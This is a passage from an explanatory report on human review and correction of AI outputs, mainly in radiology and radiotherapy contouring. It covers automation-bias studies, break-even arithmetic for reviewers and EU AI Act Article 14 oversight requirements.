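| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that these figures can't be applied directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The table also has no results for unaided reading, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 cases the radiologists would have got right alone.

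Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, made that comparison with a commercial AI system. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone. Six weeks later they read the same cases with AI, which marked suspicious regions. In 14 of the cases, the AI had missed the cancer. The median reader found 71% of those cancers (about ten) without AI and 39% (five or six) with it.

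An eye tracker recorded 0.44 fixations per second on the missed cancers with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. That drop of about 6% seems too small to explain the missed cancers by itself. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

Readers did better with AI than without it even when it raised false alarms. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. Readers can examine and reject a wrong mark, but they get no hint to check a cancer the AI left unmarked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers therefore recommend tuning such systems to miss fewer cancers. But more marks take longer to check. Median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

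All ten readers worked without AI first, so some of the change could come from the order. A false mark can also mislead less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI had marked a false finding, inexperienced readers rated the scans "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way.

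Smaller errors can mislead people too. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, making them wrong but plausible. The radiologists followed the altered advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

### People also overrule the machine

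People do sometimes reject what a machine proposes. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* counted 86 instances in which at least five radiologists contradicted the AI about a fracture, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them. These figures don't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists accepted.

People may check a machine more critically than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either a person or an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a person (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

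Scepticism can also lead people to reject good advice. DOTmed reports that radiologists in a Swedish screening trial of about 55,000 women recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist, even though the AI identified cancer at a higher rate.

A tool can cause automation bias and still be worth using. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* reports that the AI was wrong in 12% of cases, and that readers accepted 70% of its missed findings. But with the AI, their overall score rose from 68.9% to 90.0%, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, and they needed 17 seconds less per image. The AI evidently prevented many more mistakes than it caused, which it couldn't have done if the readers had been nearly perfect without it.

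### Editing a proposed outline

Anchoring matters more when a doctor edits an AI's outline than when a radiologist rates a mammogram. The radiologist can accept or reject the AI's rating, but the doctor can also move the outline only part of the way to where it should be.

Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, measured this in bladder cancer treatment. The bladder changes shape from hour to hour, so before each treatment session software transfers the target outline from an earlier scan to a new one, and a doctor corrects it. In the experiment, 13 doctors corrected outlines from three transfer methods without knowing which method had produced each one.

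The researchers focused on 13 stretches of the border where two of the methods differed by more than 5 millimetres. They worked out the border's true position from nearby landmarks such as bone, which avoided the circularity of judging the doctors against an outline that another doctor had drawn after seeing the machine's.

For each doctor and each stretch, the researchers compared the doctor's corrected versions of a better and a worse starting outline. If the doctors had fully corrected both, the outline that started worse would have ended up worse only about half the time, by chance. It ended up worse in 151 of 169 comparisons (89%).

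On average, the doctors' corrections left about 70% of the original error, so an outline that was 10 millimetres off would end up about 7 millimetres off. The best doctor left 43% of the error and the worst left all of it. Doctors with more than two years of contouring experience left 12 to 13 percentage points less than those with under two years.

The doctors did respond to the errors, since they moved the worse outline further in 119 of the 169 comparisons. That looks more like anchoring than a failure to check. Uncertainty probably contributed too, because a doctor who isn't sure where the border belongs has some reason to compromise with the software. The target includes tissue that may contain microscopic cancer, and Buchner, Osuala and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy*, point out that such a target can't be seen directly on a scan.

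Adding more doctors would not have solved the problem. When Guberina and colleagues combined all 13 doctors' corrections into a consensus outline, 62% of the error remained, and the improvement was not significant. Averaging removes errors that point in different directions, but these doctors had all started from the same wrong outline. A second opinion is independent only if the second doctor starts from the bare scan or a different outline.

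Another correction round might remove some of the remaining error. If each round left 70% of the error present at its start, two rounds would leave 49% of the original error and three would leave about 34%. But a doctor who has just moved a border to where she thinks it belongs may see no reason to move it again.

### More consistent, less accurate

Editing an AI outline can even produce a worse result than drawing one by hand. In *Clinical validation of AI-assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two oncologists outlined the prostate and nearby organs by hand, then edited AI outlines of the same patients two months later. The table gives average Dice scores against a reference that three experts agreed on.

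| Structure and oncologist | AI alone | AI, then edited | Drawn by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, first oncologist | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Prostate, second oncologist | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Bladder, first oncologist | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Bladder, second oncologist | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Editing closed about two-thirds of the gap between the AI's outline of the prostate and the oncologist's own. The edited outlines of the bladder, which has a clearer border, were at least as good as the hand-drawn ones.

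The two oncologists also agreed with each other much better when they edited prostate outlines than when they drew them by hand. The Dice score between their outlines rose from 0.78 to 0.89, even though both oncologists became less accurate. A hospital that judged the tool by how well its doctors agreed would wrongly conclude that the outlines had improved.

Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that the oncologists may have deliberately stopped when an outline was good enough. This is plausible, because the differences in dose mostly disappeared once the planning software had recalculated the treatment for each outline. If so, the oncologists were following something like the stopping rule, and their remaining errors weren't worth another round. We can't tell from the Dice scores alone whether they sensibly decided to stop or failed to see the error.

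Records of how much people edit have the same limitation. *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy* (2025) found that staff edited less after the first two months, until about 40% of outlines needed no changes. Users said they had learned to make only the edits that could affect treatment, but growing complacency would also have reduced editing.

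### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that the share of cancers readers miss rises as cancer becomes less common. In North American screening, only about 0.4% of women have cancer. A reader who rarely finds it may stop searching sooner or demand stronger evidence before flagging a case.

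The same thing probably happens when people check a machine. As a model improves, its errors become rarer, and the people reviewing it may catch a smaller share of them. If a hospital replaces a model that has a 5% error rate with one that has a 1% error rate, it can't assume that its doctors will still catch the same share of errors.

Most experiments are a poor guide here because they include so many errors. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the suggestions were wrong in 30% of the main set, and the AI was wrong in 28 of Taib's 60 cases. Readers who see that many errors may well learn to distrust the system. But they also know that no patient depends on their answers, so they may take less care than they would at work.

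Sorting cases with AI can change how common targets are among the cases people review. If the AI removes mammograms that look normal, cancers make up a larger share of the rest. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that this could lead radiologists to unconsciously change how readily they flag a case. Wolfe notes that cancers would still be rare, since removing half of the mammograms would only double the cancer rate to 0.8%.

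A hospital can measure what share of errors its staff catch by planting known errors among ordinary outputs. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong prescription or an unusual safety margin in five of 20 automatically generated prostate treatment plans, which five medical physicists then reviewed. But staff would normally see far fewer wrong plans than one in four.

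The hospital could plant an error in one of every 100 outputs, which would keep errors rare. After 5,000 outputs it would have planted 50 errors, and if staff caught 30 of them, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. The software would have to remove every planted error before anyone used the result. The planted errors also need to resemble the model's real mistakes, because people will catch a mask on the wrong organ more easily than a border 5 millimetres off.

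### When review makes results worse

Reviewers can damage correct outputs as well as repair wrong ones. Let e be the share of outputs the machine gets wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and fixes, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The error rate after review is

e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f

Review lowers the error rate only if e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f. Rearranging gives the break-even error rate:

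e = f / (d + f)

If a reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct outputs, review breaks even at a machine error rate of 0.02 / 0.62, or about 3.2%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 outputs at different machine error rates.

| Machine error rate | Errors before review | Errors fixed | New errors | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 18 | 58 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
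| 3.2% | 32 | 19 | 19 | 32 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 |

If a system has a 1% error rate, a reviewer who fixes 60% of its errors but wrongly changes 2% of its correct outputs will more than double the number of errors. In 1,000 outputs, the reviewer would fix six of the ten errors but introduce about 20 new ones among the 990 correct outputs, leaving about 24 errors.

Partial corrections raise the break-even rate. If a reviewer removes only 30% of the total error, as the doctors in the bladder study did on average, d is 0.30 and the break-even rate is about 6.3%. This is only a rough guide, because it treats a 30% reduction in error, measured in millimetres, as if the reviewer had fixed 30% of the errors.

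The formula also weights all mistakes equally. If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a wrong change, the break-even rate falls to 0.02 / (10 × 0.60 + 0.02), or 0.33%. Review is therefore easier to justify for catching missed tumours than for correcting slightly untidy borders.

How rare errors are affects both d and f. A reviewer who becomes more reluctant to change anything will catch fewer errors but also damage fewer correct outputs. If the catch rate fell to 40% and wrong changes to 0.5%, the break-even rate would be 1.2%, lower than before. A reviewer who catches fewer errors can therefore be more useful if wrong changes fall by a larger proportion.

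Even above the break-even rate, the improvement may not be worth the time. At a 5% error rate, review removes a net 11 errors per 1,000 outputs. If each output takes only 4 seconds to check, as the good masks in the Google campaign did, the reviewer spends about 6 minutes checking per net error removed, plus the time to make corrections.

Reviewing selected outputs is usually better than reviewing all of them. Suppose the machine makes ten errors in 1,000 outputs, and eight of them are among the 100 outputs with the lowest confidence. Reviewing only those 100 fixes about five errors and adds about two, which leaves seven. Reviewing all 1,000 would leave 24. As with the vehicles' requests for help, this works only if low confidence identifies the likely errors.

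### Does correcting a system change people's opinion of it?

People who trust a system less might check it more carefully, or they might stop using it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), Donald Honeycutt and two colleagues studied whether correcting a system lowers trust in it. They showed 153 people 90 photographs in which software had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had actually drawn the boxes by hand and deliberately made errors in 18 of the photographs.

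Some participants only marked each result right or wrong. Others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and the researchers told them the system would learn from their corrections. The people who corrected boxes thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less than those who only marked results. Both effects were small, with a generalised eta squared (roughly the share of variation that a factor explains) of 0.035 for perceived accuracy and 0.049 for trust. The result was the same whether the system seemed to improve, stay the same or get worse.

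That study couldn't show whether the cause was correcting the system or believing that it was learning. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated the two. Its first experiment kept accuracy at 80% and had four conditions, which covered every combination of whether participants corrected boxes and whether they were told the system was learning.

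Two further experiments used software that classified textbook passages as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that most influenced its choice. Some people gave no feedback, some corrected the subject and rated the words, and others did both and also chose better words.

| Experiment | People | Effect of more detailed feedback on perceived accuracy | Effect on trust | Perceived accuracy over three rounds |
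|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces in photographs | 107 | not significant (p = 0.050) | not significant | fell (effect size 0.022) |
| Text, online workers | 144 | not significant (p = 0.39) | not significant (p = 0.43) | rose (0.166) |
| Text, students | 94 | not significant (p = 0.42) | not significant (p = 0.23) | rose (0.045) |

Honeycutt and colleagues write in their abstract that correcting boxes lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but neither effect was statistically significant in the new experiment, though the one on perceived accuracy came close. The only significant effect of correcting boxes was that people thought the system had got worse over time (effect size 0.037). The experiment also reused data from the 2020 study for two of its four conditions, so it isn't an independent replication.

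Telling participants that the system was learning made no significant difference to anything the researchers measured. Those participants also had to wait 45 seconds between rounds while the system supposedly updated, so the wait doesn't seem to have harmed their opinion of the system much.

Honeycutt and colleagues think correcting an obvious mistake makes it more memorable, whereas choosing the most relevant words feels more like teaching the system one's own preferences. They acknowledge that they didn't vary subjectivity directly. The text tasks also differed in other ways, and the highlighted words gave people some explanation of the software's choices.

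None of the experiments tested whether lower trust leads people to catch more errors, but they do show that some errors are easy to see. Of the 111 people who began the face experiment, 107 correctly identified at least 75% of the wrong results and at least 75% of the right ones. Ordinary people are good at noticing a missing box around a face, while experienced readers of medical images overlooked most of the cancers that an AI had failed to mark. A catch rate for one kind of image is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another.

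### Quick responses or time to think

Designers disagree about whether a correction tool should respond as fast as possible. One argument for speed is that people are more willing to correct a system when they can see that their corrections help. Honeycutt and colleagues cite earlier research in which users became frustrated and unsure what to do next when they couldn't see how their feedback had changed the model. Long waits also made the LEGO builders work more slowly.

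The opposing argument is that a quick answer discourages people from thinking. Cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists or compulsory pauses, make people think before they accept a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 people. Participants saw a photograph of a meal, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions with explanations, but a quarter of the time it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate.

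In one version, people had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds while a message said the AI was processing the image. In a third, they had to click to see the AI's suggestion. Two comparison versions showed the suggestion immediately.

| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
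| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, though people still did much worse than those with no AI. They followed the AI's wrong suggestion on 48% of these questions, down from 64%. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a 30-second wait to asking people for their own answer.

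Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain. People also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5 versus 2.64), and those who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chose software based on doctors' preferences might therefore pick the version that lets the most errors through.

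The benefits also differed between people who enjoy demanding mental work and people who don't. Both groups became better at spotting the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only those who enjoy such work also became significantly better at finding the best replacement. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which studies the same idea in AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can add mental effort and make people perform worse.

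Whether a compulsory wait is worthwhile depends on how common errors are. Suppose a 30-second pause before every output helps people catch 19 more of every 100 wrong outputs, the average gain for the three designs. If a quarter of the outputs are wrong, people wait about 10 minutes for each extra error they catch. If 1% are wrong, they wait more than 4 hours. A pause before every output is therefore hard to justify when the model is accurate, but a pause before a few uncertain or dangerous outputs may be reasonable.

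The arguments for speed and for thinking time conflict less if they apply to different moments in the round. The software can wait before showing its first mask, so that the doctor has time to form her own view, and then redraw the mask instantly after she clicks, since a delay at that point would only keep her from seeing whether the click worked.

Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, advises trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI's. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* he describes this as the easiest protection against anchoring. When the AI's job is to outline tumours, making the doctor draw every border first would defeat the purpose of using it. She could instead click once on each tumour she finds before the software shows its masks. The clicks would take a few seconds and could serve as prompts for the model,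 and the software could then point out any tumour that only she or only the model had found. This should protect her from overlooking a tumour because the model missed it, but once a mask appears, its border can still anchor her.

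## What human oversight requires of a correction loop

Human oversight means that a person has the ability and duty to understand, monitor, override or stop an automated system. A doctor may mark the tumours herself before she opens the software's masks and then correct the mask on every scan on her list, but each correction changes only one result. To oversee the software, she also needs the power to refuse its help or switch it off, knowledge of where it tends to fail, and a view of its errors across many patients.

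### A fault no single doctor can see

Suppose a hospital has 20 doctors who each outline 100 livers a year. One patient in 20 has cirrhosis, a scarring that changes the liver's shape and texture. The model draws a bad mask for 30% of these patients and for 5% of everyone else. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| | Patients without cirrhosis | Patients with cirrhosis |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per doctor | 95 | 5 |
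| Bad masks per doctor | about 5 | 1 or 2 |
| Scans in the whole hospital | 1,900 | 100 |
| Bad masks in the whole hospital | 95 (5%) | 30 (30%) |
| Bad masks left if doctors catch 60% | 38 (2%) | 12 (12%) |

Each doctor sees about six bad masks a year, and one or two of them belong to patients with cirrhosis, which doesn't look unusual. She can correct all six, so that each of her patients gets a good mask, and still not know that the model fails six times as often on patients with cirrhosis.

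The model's higher error rate on patients with cirrhosis matters even if every correction is perfect, because another hospital with less careful doctors may be using the same model. If those doctors catch only 60% of bad outlines, 12% of patients with cirrhosis end up with one, compared with 2% of other patients. To find the problem, someone has to pool the corrections from all 20 doctors and sort them by patient group. That person also needs the authority to stop the hospital from using the model on patients with cirrhosis.

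Sorting patients this way requires sensitive data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, allows organisations that use high-risk AI systems to process such data to detect bias, if this is strictly necessary and they follow safeguards such as deleting the data afterwards. The regulation explicitly does not require them to check for bias.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

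Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. The person needs causal power, the ability to change what happens. They need epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the system, the situation and the likely effects of stepping in. They need self-control, which a person loses during a seizure, for example. And they need fitting intentions, meaning they want to do the job properly.

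The doctor in the example has causal power over each mask but probably not over whether the hospital keeps the model. She lacks epistemic access to the pattern, however closely she studies each scan. A labeller paid per mask might have both and still fail the last condition, because careful checking lowers their pay. Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, similarly warns in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives.

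A person can also meet the conditions at first but not later. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and gets worse at noticing what a draft leaves out. A young doctor who has only edited AI outlines might have the same problem, since she has had little practice deciding where a border belongs.

### What Article 14 asks for

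The EU's AI Act turns some of this into law. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many medical products and most remote face recognition. Its main duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system. The deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital. According to the text in European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who oversee it must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

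- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

A tool that lets a doctor click on errors, undo clicks and reject the mask gives the doctor much of the fourth ability but much less of the first. For the first, the provider would also have to tell the hospital about the model's known weaknesses and give it a way to notice new ones, such as a report of corrections by type of patient.

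Because Article 14 concerns systems in use, people who correct masks for a training set aren't providing the oversight it describes, even though they may improve the model more than any doctor does. The article doesn't require a person to check every output, except for certain biometric identifications. A hospital that reviewed only the least certain masks could probably comply if the risks were low enough, though this is an inference from the word "proportionate".

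The Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), takes a stricter view in its non-binding guide to Article 14. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person validate each action before it takes effect, even when there are many actions. In one example, a doctor validates or adjusts each dose proposed by a smart insulin pump before the patient refills the pump.

The clause on automation bias is unusual because it writes a finding from psychology into law. But people can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. A provider might argue that an on-screen warning had made doctors aware of the bias, even if they still missed as many tumours as before.

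In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find that this clause places too much of the burden on providers and doesn't adequately address two causes of the bias, the design of the system and the context of its use. For example, a provider can control whether the software shows its mask before or after the doctor looks at the scan, but the hospital decides how many scans she has to finish by noon. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce.

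The original text of the Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), requires deployers such as the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

No one has yet settled how an inspector would check any of this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there are no clear standards for when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias. Official technical standards are supposed to help, since a company that follows them is presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one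 standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the one on logging and human oversight was still in development.

### Two people for one face

Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception therefore covers some situations in which a wrong match could lead to someone being detained.

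A second reviewer helps most if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of wrong matches and mistakenly rejects 5% of correct ones. Adding a second, independent reviewer reduces the share of wrong matches that get through from 40% to 16%, but raises the share of correct matches rejected from 5% to about 10%.

The word "separately" suggests that the second reviewer shouldn't simply approve the first one's decision, but the article doesn't say whether she may see it. Even if she doesn't, both reviewers see the same two faces the software paired, so the same resemblance can mislead both. The 13 doctors who corrected bladder outlines had a similar problem, because they all started from the same wrong border.

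Two reviewers also can't make up for a very inaccurate system. Green reports that Detroit's police chief admitted the department's face recognition was wrong 96% of the time. Out of 100 such matches, the two reviewers above would confirm about 15 wrong ones and fewer than four right ones, so about four out of five confirmed matches would be wrong. Real officers might do worse. Green cites a study of live face recognition in London in which police judged matches correct at three times the true rate.

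### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, Article 14 doesn't yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed it that July because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The wording didn't change, and the new dates depend on the kind of system.

| System | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification and other uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
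| AI in medical devices and some other regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | not directly, but machinery law must include similar requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| AI in road vehicles | not directly, because vehicle law covers them |

The liver model would normally fall in the second row, and National Law Review also names medical devices among the products with the later date. But the duties may shrink before then, because the amendment lets the European Commission limit Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies, so makers of outlining software can't yet know whether they will have to follow Article 14 in full.

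The amendment counts a component as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A camera that detects pedestrians for a delivery robot should qualify, but one that only helps the robot choose a quicker route probably wouldn't, because the amendment's explanatory text excludes functions that only improve performance or efficiency.

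Older systems get a further exemption. If a company sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant change to the design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The explanatory text on this exemption doesn't mention retraining, so it is unclear whether a tool that learns from its users' corrections would lose it.

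An older rule, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. According to the World Economic Forum, regulators have said that a token human review doesn't get around this. The reviewer must be allowed to reverse the outcome and must know enough to consider all the relevant information. A police force that detained people based on face matches nobody had properly checked could therefore already be breaking data protection law, though separate rules govern much of police work.

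### Enough time, a safe default and enough staff

Article 14 sets no minimum review time, no limit on how many cases one person may handle, and no rule for what happens if nobody answers. Some requirements seem to follow from the text, but they are inferences.

| What the loop needs | What the law states | What one can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Time to judge | People must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system | They need long enough to find the errors |
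| A safe default | People must be able to halt the system in a safe state | The system should also be safe if nobody responds |
| Enough staff | Deployers must assign competent people and support them | The number of people should match the workload |

Suppose a hospital has 120 scans a day and doctors need three minutes for each, about as long as nnInteractive's users took. The doctors would need six hours. If the hospital schedules two, they have one minute per scan. They can still override any mask, but they may not have time to find the ones that need it. This would be hard to call effective oversight, though the hospital has not broken any numerical limit, because the law sets none.

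The hospital could find out how much time doctors need by giving them test scans with known errors and varying the time limit at random. Comparing quick and slow reviews in the ordinary log wouldn't work, because doctors spend longer on difficult scans. They might catch fewer errors in their slowest reviews because those errors are harder to see.

The law comes closer to dealing with timeouts. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system can't override. One such constraint could prevent software from treating silence as approval. If a mask became final whenever a doctor failed to respond within ten minutes, masks made during the busiest hours would get the least supervision. The safer rule for radiotherapy is to label the mask as unreviewed and keep the planning software from using it.

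Waiting for a human isn't always safe. If a model detects a possible brain haemorrhage at night and no radiologist is available, it is better to alert the emergency team immediately and tell them that nobody has checked the finding. A false alarm would take a few minutes of their time, but a delay could kill the patient. A robotaxi that stops when nobody answers its request for help is usually safe, but during San Francisco's power cut some stopped cars blocked emergency services, so a "safe state" also has to be safe for people outside the vehicle.

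The law is vaguest about staffing. "Necessary support" could mean enough colleagues to keep the queue short, or only a manual and a phone number. Waits grow steeply as operators become almost fully occupied, so a company that staffs for the average hour will have too few people in a busy one. The work also has to be bearable. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on research into what makes a good job, suggests that overseers who identify with their role see their contribution as meaningful. Seeing it that way may be difficult for someone who spends eight hours approving masks that are nearly always right.

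### Is a hurried check better than none?

One good argument for human checks is that a model follows the patterns in its training data, while a person can take account of unusual circumstances, such as a scar from an operation missing from that data. Another is that someone has to answer for the result, and AESIA stresses that this responsibility stays with people. In its original proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission called human oversight "strictly necessary" to reduce risks to safety and fundamental rights.

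A slow and imperfect check can also be a small burden compared with the harm it prevents. Suppose the two reviewers of Detroit's matches each spend ten minutes on every match. Reviewing 100 matches then takes about 33 hours of their combined time and stops about 81 wrong ones. That is about 25 minutes for each wrong match stopped, which is little compared with a night in a cell for an innocent person.

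Green thinks this relies too much on people being able to do the job. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how governments should use algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress that people must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining that word precisely. He concludes that the great majority of research shows people can't reliably do what these policies ask. They accept wrong advice, reject good advice, and often do no better when given explanations.

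He also argues that such policies do harm by making flawed systems look safe and shifting blame to the people at the bottom. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false face match, the three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The officers did investigate badly, but the department's leaders had chosen a system they knew was usually wrong.

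A correction loop can shift blame in the same way. If a hospital gives a doctor one minute per scan and she approves a mask that misses part of a tumour, the record contains her name and approval but may omit the manager who set the schedule and the company that sold the model. Verfassungsblog (2025) makes a related criticism of Article 14, arguing that it requires almost superhuman abilities from overseers and that oversight could become an empty shell.

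Green's evidence doesn't apply equally to all perception systems, though. Much of it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A judge can't see that such a prediction is wrong by looking at the defendant, whereas a labeller can see at a glance that a mask extends onto the road. Mammograms are closer to Green's cases, because even experienced readers often overlook cancers that the software misses. Green also cites an evaluation in which child-welfare workers overrode many of an algorithm's errors, so human review can succeed even with predictions.

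Replies to this kind of criticism mostly try to repair oversight. For Sterz and colleagues, a hurried reviewer lacks one or more of the four conditions, and the remedy is to provide them. Laux's phrase "institutionalised distrust" suggests building institutions that allow for unreliable overseers. Green accepts that better design could help, including asking people for their own answer before they see the machine's, but doubts that it can fix the problem completely. He asks how government staff can check the quality of a system that was adopted because it outperforms them.

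He doesn't want to remove people either. He proposes that a government agency first justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. The evidence would come from experiments with ordinary people, then with the professionals who will use the system, followed by monitoring once it is in use.

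The point about evidence, at least, seems to apply to hospitals and vehicle fleets too. Keeping the power to stop a system takes almost no time on an ordinary day, so there is little reason to give it up. Checking every case takes a lot of time and can add errors if the model is accurate, so whoever proposes it should have to show that reviewers catch enough errors to justify it. If reviewers don't, the hospital can give them more time, have them check fewer and riskier cases, or stop using the model.

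Green's last objection is that governments shouldn't use some systems, such as police face recognition, however accurate they are. Better evidence wouldn't answer this objection. In such cases, good human oversight could make matters worse by making an unjust system easier to defend.

### Records an outsider can use

An outsider, such as an inspector or a patient's lawyer, can judge a correction loop only from its records. AESIA recommends that the system log what it proposed and what the person finally did. For an outlining tool, that means keeping the original and corrected masks and recording the model version, how long the review took, and whether the doctor had seen the mask before forming her own view.

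The inspector can compare the two masks to calculate the override rate, the share of outputs that the reviewer changed. Green notes that official guidance on the GDPR treats very frequent agreement with the machine as a sign that the human check isn't real. The following example, with 1,000 outputs, ten of them wrong, shows why frequent agreement is a poor test by itself.

| Reviewer | Override rate | Errors fixed | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors left |
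|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error | 1% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Misses every error and changes ten good outputs | 1% | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The best and worst reviewers have the same override rate, and the rate of the reviewer who approves everything is only slightly different. Override rates are more useful when the inspector compares them between groups. If doctors override 30% of masks for patients with cirrhosis and 5% for everyone else, the model probably has a problem. If doctors in one clinic override masks far less often than colleagues elsewhere with similar patients, the problem is probably in that clinic.

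An inspector can tell the three reviewers apart by planting errors, because the inspector then knows the right answers. AESIA recommends a "forced error mode" for this, but only in test environments, since a planted error in live use could cause a real mistake. However, doctors who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual. One compromise would be to plant errors in old scans from patients whose treatment is over, and mix those scans into doctors' ordinary work. Missing a planted error then couldn't harm anyone, though this departs from the letter of AESIA's advice.

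The hospital also has to plant enough errors in each group. If it planted 50 at random, only two or three would involve patients with cirrhosis. With 50 in each group, it could detect a large difference in catch rates but not a small one.

For each timeout, the log should record when it happened, how long the system waited, what it did when nobody answered, and what a later reviewer thinks it should have done. If 20 of 1,000 requests timed out and all 20 did so in the same hour, the loop failed when people needed it most, even though the overall rate may sound acceptable.

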